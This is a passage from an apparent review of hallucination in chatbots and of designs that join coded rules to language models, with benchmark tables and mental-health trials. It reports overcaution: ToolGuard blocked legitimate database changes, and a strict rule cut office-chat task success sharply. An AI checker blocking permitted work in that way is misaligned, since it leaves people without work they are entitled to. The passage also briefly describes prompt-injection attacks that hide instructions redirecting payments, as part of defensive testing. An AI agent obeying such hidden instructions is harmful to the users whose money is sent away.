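$$P(y \mid x) \approx \prod_t \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t}).$$

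Suppose a user asks when Henry was born. The retriever gives the passage about him a weight of 0.7 and one about an older player 0.3. The generator gives "1977" a probability of 95% with the first passage. With the second, it gives "1977" 5% and "1931" 60%. The combined probability of "1977" is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 68%. "1931" gets about 18%, all from the wrong passage. Because the probabilities are combined at every token, a reply can also mix one man's birthday with another man's club.

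RAG-Sequence avoids this by writing a whole candidate reply from each passage before weighing the candidates. FiD-RAG lets the generator use all the passages at once, without weighting them. All the systems used BART as the generator. Researchers from the laboratory that built the systems judged about 100 replies from each, on topics absent from training.

| System | Passages | Some false content | Some correct knowledge | Engaging |
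|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | 0 | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% | 71.2% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

Retrieval cut the share of replies with false content from 68.2% to 7.9% in the best case. The judges worked in the same laboratory, so they were not independent, but bias is unlikely to explain such a large drop. FiD-RAG made more than twice as many errors with 25 passages as with five, presumably because the extra passages were less relevant and gave the generator more facts to confuse. The replies also became somewhat less engaging, which Shuster and colleagues attribute to some systems relying too heavily on the retrieved text.

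Errors can still occur at each step. The query may be poor. For example, "When was he born?" does not identify the person, and the systems did much worse when they searched with only the latest message instead of the whole conversation. The search may find the wrong passage or an outdated one, as with Henry's job at Monaco. The generator may ignore a correct passage, because the passage only changes the probabilities and a strong association from training can outweigh it. It may also add a detail that the passage does not contain. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that cited a real paper about SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and said the questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper stresses that the answers should not change over time. The reference led to a real paper with the right title, so a user would have to read the paper to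 discover the error.

### Current models over several turns

*HalluHard* measures hallucination in conversations with recent LLMs. Each conversation begins with a difficult question about law, research papers, medical guidelines or programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so the tested model gives three replies. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. An automatic judge picks five claims from each reply, finds the source cited for each claim and reads the full text. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source does not exist as described or does not support the claim. For programming questions, the judge instead looks for invented packages and functions, and a single one fails the whole reply.

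| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Web search halved Opus's average error rate, but it did not help GPT-5.2 on legal cases or Opus on programming. The averages mix shares of claims with shares of replies. Without programming, search lowered the rate from 71% to 31% for Opus and from 61% to 46% for GPT-5.2.

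Search mainly reduced faulty references. On research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. But even with search, 29.5% of Opus's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's went beyond what the source supported. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus tended to cite encyclopaedic pages, which probably explains part of the difference between them.

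These rates don't measure how often chatbots are wrong in general, because Fan and colleagues deliberately chose obscure subjects. Half of the research questions came from papers with 5 to 30 citations. The study also counts a true claim with the wrong source as a hallucination. The judge was imperfect too, and in a check of about 120 claims it agreed with people 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. Error rates are far lower on easier material. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5-thinking with web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, and that the GPT-5 family got only about 1% of claims wrong on a test of longer answers about well-documented topics, even without search.

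Newer models also do better. GPT-5.2-thinking averaged 53.8% without search, compared with 64.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5-thinking, and several later generations have followed. OpenAI reports a much lower hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the size of the difference is uncertain. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the launch post first gave 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, then 2% and 9.4% about three hours later. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate. Both versions show a large improvement, but they are OpenAI's measurements of its own product and provide little evidence about long conversations.

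In *HalluHard*, models made errors more often in later turns in the three domains with citations. Fan and colleagues think this happens because the models build on their own earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn did appear again later, but most did not, so this can't be the whole explanation. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, since they asked for more detail. In programming, errors became less common in later turns, apparently because the conversations narrowed from building something to fixing a particular function.

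The test would also miss some contradictions between turns. If a model gives two incompatible dates and cites a supporting source for each, the judge will pass both claims.

### Declining to answer

A model can avoid a false statement by admitting that it doesn't know, and how a test treats such replies can change the ranking of the models. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, gives one point for a correct answer, takes one away for a wrong answer, and gives nothing for declining. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5, so guessing pays only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong. The company separately reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by all questions that the model did not answer correctly. Here are three invented models with 100 questions each:

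| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| B | 50 | 5 | 45 | 45 | 10% |
| C | 90 | 10 | 0 | 80 | 100% |

B can answer fewer questions correctly than A but scores higher because it declines most of the questions it can't answer. C has the same hallucination rate as A, although it makes a quarter as many errors. The rate measures how a model responds to questions it can't answer correctly, not how often a user will read something false.

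The most accurate model can give more false answers than a less accurate one. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of single questions from fields such as law and health, revised in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) was 46, which implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong. So it answered wrongly on roughly two-thirds of the questions it failed to get right. This share is called the hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%, but was not among the top three by net score. It must therefore have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and declined nearly all the others. Which model is better depends on whether the user can easily check an answer.

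Declining to answer can hide ignorance in other tests as well. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small open models each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated in 30% of cases and Gemma-2-9B in 58.67%. The whole difference arises because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma under 3%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-Mini each declined about half. Vectara ranks models by how faithfully they summarise documents, leaving out those that a model refuses to summarise. It publishes the share of documents summarised next to the hallucination rate, because a model can improve its rate by refusing the difficult ones.

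Models also don't decline to answer when it would help most. Fan and colleagues asked short questions about works of art and research papers, some obscure and some invented. The models declined more often when the work was invented and gave false answers more often when it was real but obscure. The researchers suspect that training leaves enough trace of an obscure painter to make a guess worthwhile, but none of an invented one. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models make the most errors on facts seen only once in training. The models also declined much more often in this test than when they wrote long replies, so a good score on short questions may overstate how often a chatbot will decline to answer in conversation.

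## Joining rules to neural models

An LLM often guesses when it should decline to answer, but a developer can use ordinary code to decide whether it answers. Many current systems combine rules and neural networks in this way. The rules determine everything the user reads in some systems and only block certain actions in others. The model still predicts whatever the rules do not determine, and those predictions can be wrong.

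### The model interprets and the flow replies

In *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning*, Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues (2024) describe a design in which the LLM normally writes nothing that the user sees. They work at Rasa, which makes software for building chatbots and includes the design in its product under the name CALM. For each task, a developer still writes a flow, with a template for every question and answer.

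The LLM receives the conversation so far, the flows and the current slots. It only translates the user's latest message into commands from a list of seven. For example, "I want to transfer $55 to John" becomes `StartFlow(transfer_money)`, `SetSlot(recipient, John)` and `SetSlot(amount, 55)`. Ordinary code checks these commands, fills the slots and runs the flow until the flow requires another message from the user. In this example, the code can skip the questions about the recipient and the amount.

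An LLM can interpret messages that handwritten patterns would miss. If the system asks whether a user is travelling in economy class and the user replies "sadly", the model sets the economy-class slot to true. If the user types only "card", the model can output the command `Clarify`, and the system asks whether to freeze, unfreeze or cancel the card. Ready-made flows handle corrections, interruptions and cancellations, so the developer only has to describe the normal course of each task.

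The designer can check these flows before release with the same graph searches that work for telephone menus. No command lets the model skip a step, so a user who tricks it into ignoring its instructions still can't avoid the balance check before a transfer. Bocklisch and colleagues conclude that malicious instructions cannot override the business logic. This is true of the order of steps, but a model that is tricked or makes an error can still start the wrong flow or put the wrong value in a slot. *ADL* (2025), which presents another chatbot language, also describes CALM as strictly following predefined logic.

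To test the design, Bocklisch and colleagues built a banking assistant twice, once with CALM and GPT-4 and once with Rasa's older method, in which a classifier assigns each message to one of a fixed set of intents. The CALM version passed 95.8% of 71 test conversations, and the older version passed 47.9%. The CALM version also needed fewer lines of code and data (1,169 versus 1,713). But Rasa was testing its own product, and its developers built both versions using the tests as a guide. The tests varied what users did, such as changing their minds, but not how they phrased it, so they provide little evidence about how often the LLM misinterprets real customers.

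Two optional features weaken the designer's control. An LLM can rephrase the templates to suit the conversation, but Bocklisch and colleagues warn that this may change their meaning. For general questions, the system can search a collection of documents and have an LLM write the answer. A bank that uses both features still controls how transfers happen but not everything the system tells customers about fees.

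*Lighthouse* (Aydin, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for exploring civil rights archives from South Carolina that handles general questions differently. A rule-based component returns expert-vetted answers with citations, and a fine-tuned LLM can respond to questions the experts did not anticipate. The researchers intend the system to learn which component to use by weighing the benefit of an answer against its risk. The experts control every word of the vetted answers, but the program can still match a question to the wrong answer, as ELIZA did.

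### An orchestrator for the stages

A designer can also let the LLM write its own messages while code controls the stage of the conversation. In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compare this design with an agent that has all the rules in one prompt. They work at Observe.AI, which sells such systems to call centres.

One approach represents a business procedure as a graph of stages. For a loan, the stages might be checking the customer's identity, credit, finances and risk, and then making the decision. At each stage, the LLM receives only the instructions and tools for that stage. When a tool returns a result, an *orchestrator*, which is ordinary program code, evaluates a condition such as `riskLevel == 'acceptable'`, selects the next stage, and replaces the LLM's instructions and tools. The LLM cannot approve a loan during the identity check because it does not have the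 approval tool yet, but it could still tell the customer that the loan is approved.

The comparison agent had the whole procedure in its system prompt as if-then statements, along with all the tools. The researchers' test, JourneyBench, contains 703 conversations about online shopping, loans and telecoms, with GPT-4o playing the customer. A conversation scores zero if the agent leaves out a tool call, adds one or makes them in the wrong order. Otherwise, its score is the share of correct values in those calls.

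| Average score | GPT-4o, one prompt | GPT-4o, orchestrator | GPT-4o-mini, one prompt | GPT-4o-mini, orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete input, working tools | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.720 | 0.718 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 | 0.326 | 0.816 |
| A required detail is missing | 0.309 | 0.530 | 0.263 | 0.414 |
| Overall | 0.564 | 0.717 | 0.437 | 0.649 |

With these two models, the orchestrator helped only in conversations where something went wrong. After a tool failed, the agent with one prompt often carried on, while the agent with the orchestrator stopped. Both designs still had difficulty when the customer left out details, presumably because the LLM still has to detect the omission. GPT-4o-mini with the orchestrator also beat the larger GPT-4o without it, which matters to companies that pay for each model call.

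The benefit varied with the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score rose from 0.253 to 0.578, while Llama 3.3's rose only from 0.252 to 0.330. Haiku improved even when the input was complete and the tools worked. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may recover from failed tools without an orchestrator. The test also favours the orchestrator somewhat, because the researchers derived the correct tool calls from the same graphs that the orchestrator runs. If a graph misrepresented the business, the orchestrator would still score well for following it. Balaji and colleagues report that client call centres use the design for more than 6,000 calls a day. This is good evidence that the design is practical, but they don't report how many of those calls it handles correctly.

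An orchestrator can also apply the right rule to the wrong value. In one conversation, the customer had a credit score of 720, but the agent entered 700, an example value from the tool's description. Agents made this kind of error in both designs, though less often with the orchestrator. If a bank required a score of 710, the orchestrator would apply that rule to the entered score and turn away this customer, who qualified.

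Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint First, Model Second*, limit the model further. A program written in advance controls the whole procedure and calls the LLM only for small jobs, such as interpreting an error message. They tested the system on TravelPlanner, a set of trip-planning tasks with constraints such as never repeating a restaurant. The system passed 35.56% of the tasks, compared with 18.00% for an earlier system that used the same LLM, and broke 11 constraints compared with 275. It still failed almost two-thirds of the tasks, and because it broke so few constraints, most of those failures must have had other causes. The test did not involve conversations with users.

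### Checking each action before it runs

An operator who does not want to rebuild a working agent as a series of stages can instead place a *checker* between the agent and its tools. The checker examines each command that would change the database. The agent can still hold the conversation in any order.

The checker can be an LLM. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes an LLM checker that reads the business rules, a checklist for the command and the entire conversation. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then either lets the command through or blocks it. If it blocks a booking because the agent never offered insurance, it sends the agent a message to offer insurance first.

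Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, an earlier system by Zwerdling and colleagues. In ToolGuard, an LLM translates the rules into Python code in advance. This code checks the values in each command without reading the conversation. The table gives Pass^4 (success in all four attempts) on τ²-bench's airline tasks. For PolicyGuard, the same model served as both agent and checker.

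| Agent | No checker | PolicyGuard (LLM) | ToolGuard (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 58% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 78% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 60% | 44% |

ToolGuard made two of the three agents less reliable because it blocked legitimate changes. On the 26 tasks that required a change to the database, Sonnet's Pass^4 fell from 50% to 19%. With PolicyGuard, all three agents passed every attempt at the 24 tasks that required a refusal. PolicyGuard's 6-point gain for Sonnet amounts to only three of the 50 tasks, so the results for all three agents together are stronger evidence than any one agent's result.

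An LLM checker has an advantage with rules about the conversation itself, such as getting the customer's agreement before booking. Kang and colleagues tested a simpler version of PolicyGuard without the dialogue in its input. It allowed no change in any of 104 attempts at tasks that required one, because its input no longer showed that the customers had agreed.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, present a coded checker that stores facts from tool results and the user's messages, but never from the agent's own messages. It therefore does not record an approval just because the agent writes that the user has approved a change. Before each command, the checker compares the stored facts with the relevant rules. A confirmation from the user covers only one change, so the agent has to ask again before making another.

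Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS with Gemma, an open model with 26 billion parameters. The checker reduced the share of the agent's database changes that broke a rule from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The researchers counted violations with a separate set of rules that they wrote by hand, to avoid scoring NOMOS with its own. The violation rate without the checker depends on how strictly one reads the rule about confirmation. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together, that rate is 36.8% for the airline tasks.

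The airline agent also made far fewer changes with the checker, 116 instead of 353, yet it completed more tasks. Its Pass^4 rose from 21.2% to 34.4%, because many of the blocked changes would have been wrong. In retail, the checker made no clear difference to the share of completed tasks. The researchers work for a company that has not released the code, so others cannot fully check the results.

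They also built an LLM checker in the style of PolicyGuard and ran it with the same agent. The agent completed 47.2% of airline tasks with the LLM checker and 47.6% with the coded one. This difference could be chance, as could the differences on repeated attempts. The coded checker took about three microseconds per decision. The LLM checker made 347 model calls in 250 conversations, and the average conversation took 74% longer. The agent did clearly worse when a model on the company's own computers did the checking.

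The two kinds of checker fail in different ways. Yu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check whether the agent's changes followed the rules, and in four cases it misclassified a booking made 23 hours earlier as having missed a 24-hour deadline, an error that code would not make. But the airline also required the agent to list the details of a change before the customer agreed to it. The researchers could not express this requirement in code, so they left it out of their scoring rules. A coded checker is therefore better suited to dates, amounts and booking status, and an LLM to rules about what a customer understood and agreed to.

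### Guidance before the action

A checker that only reviews commands to change the database can act too late. In a technical support call, the agent may spend most of the conversation guiding the customer through settings on her own phone. If the agent skips a diagnostic step, it issues no command that the checker could block. PolicyGuard raised Pass^4 on τ²-bench's telecom tasks only from 19% to 20%.

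*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a system that intervenes earlier. An LLM turns the business rules into a graph of steps in advance. Before each agent reply, an LLM checker starts from the last recorded position in the graph, finds the first step the agent has not completed, and tells the agent to do it. Ordinary code stores the position, so the checker need not work it out from the whole conversation each time.

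With GPT 5.4 as both agent and checker, Pass^4 in telecom rose from 19% to 61%. The average over airline, retail and telecom rose from 42% to 62%, but retail gained only about 2 points. Telecom's larger gain makes sense because 54% of the requirements in its rules concern the order of steps, compared with less than 5% in the other two domains.

PolicyGuide does not guarantee compliance. Its code blocks only the first unauthorised change after each user message, so an agent that ignored the guidance and immediately repeated the command could make the change. Kang and colleagues describe this mode as advisory. In a CALM flow, by contrast, the model has no command for skipping a step.

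PolicyGuard, ToolGuard and NOMOS check only commands, so an operator who needs to prevent false statements to customers has to use templates or check the messages separately.

### Rules that a model writes

Translating a rulebook into code by hand takes a long time. An LLM can write the code in advance, and people can then read and test it. The LLM takes no part in applying the rules to customers. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* uses this approach for rules that generate sentences, while ToolGuard and NOMOS use it for rules about actions.

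NOMOS first splits the rulebook into clauses. For each clause, an LLM chooses a condition from a fixed list, such as "the cabin is basic economy", and names the commands that the rule should block. People wrote the code for each condition beforehand. The LLM does this five times, and NOMOS keeps only the rules that appear in a majority of the runs. Simple checks look for rules that cannot work. The program merged duplicates and removed faulty rules, which reduced the airline's proposed rules from 79 to 10 and the shop's from 53 to 5.

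The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the airline proposals and 13% of the retail ones. For example, the shop required the agent to identify each customer first. The LLM turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had been identified, including the two tools that identify customers, so no customer could have got any further. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes.

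A rule can pass these checks and still have the wrong meaning. A telecom clause required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The LLM turned it into a ban on payment requests for overdue bills, almost the opposite. Yu and colleagues caught the error by applying the rule to recorded conversations that had ended successfully, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests.

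A less obvious mistake reached the final set of rules. NOMOS blocks the flight-change command for basic economy tickets, but the same command also changes the cabin, which the airline allows. The passenger with the unchangeable cheap fare therefore could not buy an upgrade on her existing flight. The researchers' handwritten scoring rules contained the same mistake, so their figures count a few permitted upgrades as violations.

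Any manager can read the ten rules, which fit on a page, but would notice this mistake only if they also knew that one command handles both flights and cabins.

### Can a prompt replace the rules?

An operator could avoid all this work if an LLM followed written rules as reliably as code does. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, using guidelines for treating lung cancer. Their system does not hold conversations, but the test isolates the question well because the LLM and the code received exactly the same structured facts about each patient. Both had to decide which of nine sections of the guidelines applied. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the rule code, which Lu and colleagues then reviewed. The LLMs compared with the code were much smaller, with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

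The table shows how often each method chose the section that matched clinicians' actual treatment plans. Additions to the prompt are cumulative from top to bottom.

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| LLM with a list of the sections | 38.3% |
| Rules for choosing a section added to the prompt | 59.5% |
| Instruction to reason step by step added | 58.3% |
| Nine worked examples added | 35.4% |
| Code that executes the rules | 79.9% |

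Adding the rules to the prompt helped a great deal, but later additions did not close the remaining 20-point gap with the code. Most of the gap came from patients whose cancer had spread. For them, the prompt with the rules reached 49.1%, compared with 86.8% for the code. For other patients, the figures were 69.2% and 73.5%, so the small LLM followed the rules for this group almost as well as the code did.

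Running the rules in code did not help when the facts were poor. In the test above, the benchmark gave the code the correct cancer stage. When the system had to work out the stage from the patient's record, agreement was 67.0%. With the same rules, agreement fell to 24.7% when the code received a free-text summary and the LLM's guess at the stage. Choosing the section was also only one step towards a treatment plan. When Lu and colleagues let the LLM choose the section in the full system, agreement on the treatment fell by only 4.7 points.

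In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang and colleagues tested a much stronger model, GPT 5.4, with the graph of steps in its system prompt and no separate checker. On 40 telecom tasks, adding the graph to the prompt raised Pass^4 from 25% to 32.5%, while the full system, which includes the checker, reached 67.5%. On 40 retail tasks, the graph in the prompt lowered Pass^4 from 57.5% to 35%, while the full system raised it to 72.5%. PolicyGuide's checker is also an LLM, so these results don't compare a prompt with code. The full system's advantage seems to come from checking the procedure separately before each reply and recording the position in the graph outside the model.

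A prompt can replace coded rules in some cases. In JourneyBench, GPT-4o did as well with one prompt as with an orchestrator when nothing went wrong, and stronger models will probably make this true in more cases. But if an operator must rule out an action altogether, such as a refund above a legal limit, code has to block it.

### A refund that passes every rule

Suppose that a passenger booked an economy ticket a month ago, with travel insurance that covers her own illness but not a relative's. She writes, "My mum's been taken into hospital, so I can't fly on Friday. Can I cancel and get my money back?" The airline uses the cancellation rule from τ²-bench, which allows a cancellation if she booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, she is flying business class, or her insurance covers the reason.

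The airline has chosen the strictest design, in which the LLM only interprets messages:

| Step | Decided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the message | LLM | Cancellation requested; reason "illness" |
| Find the booking | code | One insured booking to Denver on Friday |
| Check that no flight has left | code | Passes |
| Check the right to cancel | code | Insurance covers "illness", so it passes |
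| Ask for confirmation | template | "Cancel Friday's flight to Denver and refund $240?" |
| Cancel and refund | code | The passenger agrees, and both succeed |
| Reply | template | "Your booking is cancelled and we have refunded $240." |

In the first step, the LLM mistakenly recorded the illness of the passenger's mother as the passenger's own. The system then applied every rule correctly, but to the wrong reason. The final message is true and matches the database, so comparing the two would not reveal the mistake, but the airline has paid a refund it did not owe. If the LLM had recorded a passenger's own illness as a relative's, the same rules would have refused a valid claim.

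The passenger could not spot the mistake from the confirmation question because it did not mention the reason. If the LLM had chosen the wrong booking, the passenger would have seen the wrong date and could have corrected it. The designer could add the question "Who is ill?" with the options "me" and "someone else", so that the LLM would not have to decide. An LLM checker that read the original message might also notice the word "mum", but a coded checker that received only the slot value would not.

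Someone also has to decide what the rule means before coding it. Qiu and colleagues give the example of "check eligibility for a refund", an instruction that an LLM may interpret differently each time. Code applies the same interpretation every time, so if the programmer mistakenly thought that the insurance covered relatives, the airline would pay every such claim.

### Upkeep and lost flexibility

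When an airline changes its rules or its software, someone has to update the flows, graphs or checks. Rasa's design reduces this work because developers no longer have to maintain hundreds of intents and example sentences along with the flows. With NOMOS, translating a revised airline rulebook takes 40 calls to an LLM, but people still have to review the resulting rules and write code for any new conditions.

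A missing rule is easy to overlook because nothing happens when it should have applied. The LLM in NOMOS proposed rules from 6 of the 8 sections of the airline's rulebook and 8 of the 12 sections of the retailer's. In the retail tests, 21 of the 40 violations that got through concerned two clauses for which NOMOS had no rule.

Rules can also conflict, as ELIZA's keywords did. If one rule blocks tool A until the agent has used tool B, and another blocks tool B until the agent has used tool A, the agent can use neither. Yu and colleagues check each rule separately, and they admit that this would miss such a conflict. Running new rules on recorded conversations can reveal some of these conflicts before customers encounter them.

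Strict rules can also prevent useful work. Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text that the agent will read. In the banking tests, a rule let the agent send money only to recipients the user had named or already paid, and this prevented every payment to the attacker's account. Success on ordinary banking tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. A similar rule in an office chat program also stopped the attacks, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Users of the chat program often wanted the agent to act on something it had found, for example to open a link that a colleague had posted, and the rule did not distinguish such links from an attacker's.

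Strict rules are therefore least limiting when users specify what they want the system to act on, as they usually do with payments and bookings. An airline can use a fixed flow for refunds and let the LLM answer questions about what to see in Denver. It still has to classify each request, and most of these systems use an LLM for that too. A passenger who writes "Is Denver still worth it if I land at midnight?" may want advice about the city or an earlier flight.

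## Comparisons with human users

Many of the results so far come from simulated customers, recorded conversations or paid raters. When people use both kinds of system themselves, researchers can also learn whether users notice a difference and which they prefer. Several such studies are in counselling and mental health, where a bad reply can do serious harm, so it matters whether the researchers looked for harm as well as satisfaction.

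### A virtual child for helpline volunteers

The Dutch children's helpline De Kindertelefoon trained more than 340 new volunteers in 2023. In a common exercise, one counsellor plays a child while another practises. The chatbot Lilobot can instead play the child, who is bullied at school. In *Controlled Yet Natural*, Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025) added an LLM to Lilobot and compared the result with the rule-based version.

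In the rule-based version, a classifier matches the trainee's message to one of a fixed set of intents. Rules then update a *belief-desire-intention* model, which records what the child believes, wants and plans to do. For example, the question "How does that make you feel?" strengthens the child's belief that the trainee can be trusted. The program uses this model to choose a reply and picks one of four prewritten wordings at random. If it recognises no intent, it bases its reply on the child's current desire, so it may answer an unrelated question with "I want you to call my school".

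In the new version, the LLM picks the intent of each message, using similar labelled messages in its prompt as a guide, and writes a reply in the style of the four prewritten ones. When no intent matches, it writes a reply without any examples. The rules still determine how a recognised message changes the child's beliefs and desires and what kind of reply follows. They also enforce the five phases of a counselling conversation, so the child may leave if the trainee shows no empathy or suggests a solution too directly. However, if the LLM picks the wrong intent, the rules change the wrong belief, and no code checks the replies that the LLM writes to unrecognised messages.

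The researchers recruited 37 university graduates online. Each person played the counsellor for 15 minutes with each version, in random order, and then rated the virtual child on scales from −3 to +3.

| Rating | With LLM | Rule-based | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude towards the child | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.08 to 1.27 |
| Human-like behaviour | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.82 |
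| Natural behaviour | 0.14 | −0.19 | −0.16 to 0.77 |
| Engagement | 2.01 | 1.84 | −0.15 to 0.47 |

Overall, 26 of the 37 participants preferred the LLM version. Engagement differed little, perhaps because helping a simulated child in distress is absorbing in either version. In written comments, four participants praised the depth of the LLM version's conversation, and none praised the other version's.

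The comparison was slightly unfair to the rule-based chatbot. Such chatbots ordinarily reply almost at once, but the researchers slowed this one to match the LLM, which took 15 to 25 seconds to reply. Ten people then complained that the rule-based version was slow.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment measured opinions and not learning. Users might enjoy talking to a virtual child that responds well to clumsy questions, yet learn habits that fail with real children. The researchers also did not count how often the LLM departed from the scenario during the experiment. In an earlier test, four coders rated 16 of its replies at 6.30 out of 7 and eight prewritten replies at 6.28, but scores so close to the maximum leave little room to detect a difference.

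### Two versions of Woebot

Woebot, the counselling program that offered users mostly fixed choices, also had an experimental version with an LLM. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of the two versions by researchers who all worked for Woebot's maker. In October 2023, 81 adults began two weeks of using the generative version and 79 began two weeks of using the rule-based one.

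Both versions led users through the same steps, such as describing a problem and challenging a negative thought. The generative version had several checks on the LLM. One classifier checked for signs that users might harm themselves or others, and another redirected off-topic messages. The prompt prohibited diagnoses and medical advice, and code searched each reply for banned words before the user saw it. The trial therefore compared rules with a tightly controlled combination of rules and an LLM, not with an unrestricted LLM.

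| Measure | Generative | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (8 to 32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with Woebot at the end (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Descriptions of the user's problem that the user accepted | 98% | 69% |
| Average number of sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |

The LLM was much better at restating users' problems, but its users were no more satisfied, though the trial was too small to rule out a difference of about two points in either direction. The third measure, called "empathic listening", only records whether users agreed when Woebot asked something like "Is that right?"

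Users also had trouble telling which version they had. In the generative group 66% identified it correctly, compared with 34% in the rule-based group. The figures would be roughly the same if two-thirds of each group had guessed "generative".

Campellone and colleagues recorded no serious adverse events, and no adverse events of any kind that they attributed to either version. Staff also read all 2,207 LLM-generated replies and found no diagnosis, advice, offensive language or answer to an off-topic question. When a user wrote only that they felt hungover, though, Woebot replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reviewers marked this reply as undesirable but not as a failure, because it broke none of the listed rules, even though it could harm someone with a drinking problem.

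The trial also provides little evidence about emergencies. The researchers excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or reported suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent. The classifier flagged messages from 17 people in the generative group and 13 in the other. As a sensible precaution, the program answered these messages with a list of helplines instead of sending them to the LLM, so the trial did not test how the LLM would respond to them.

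### What zero events can show

A trial with no serious events does not show that the risk is zero. Suppose that each user independently has a probability *p* of serious harm during the trial. The chance that *n* users all escape harm is $(1-p)^n$. The largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no harm is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

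The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

With 160 users, the upper bound on the risk of serious harm is 3/160, or about 1.9%. But only 81 of them used the LLM version, and the rest used the rule-based one. For the LLM users, the bound is 3.7%. If the true risk were that high, a service with 100,000 users would seriously harm 3,700 of them every two weeks. The trial was too small to rule this out, though nothing suggests that Woebot was this dangerous.

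A smaller risk would probably have gone unnoticed. If the LLM seriously harmed one user in 1,000, there would be a 92% chance of no cases in a group of 81. Researchers would need about 3,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Showing that one version is safer than the other takes far more users. A trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to distinguish a risk of 2 in 1,000 from 1 in 1,000 with the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference).

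The 2,207 acceptable replies would give a tighter bound, about 1 failure in 740 replies, if failures were independent, but failures in replies to the same person are not. Three of the four undesirable replies in the trial came from a single session, in which a user wrote in Spanish and Woebot answered in Spanish. The bound also applies only to people like those in the trial and to harm that the researchers would have noticed.

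Many studies do not monitor users carefully enough to notice harm. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review, found no serious adverse events that researchers had attributed directly to a chatbot, but studies reported adverse events inconsistently and often not at all. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot of a newer generative chatbot, 8% of participants triggered an automatic safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided that nobody needed to be contacted. This monitoring was better, but an alert designed to detect signs of crisis could easily miss a chatbot that repeatedly agrees with a user's unfounded suspicions.

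### Effects on depression and anxiety

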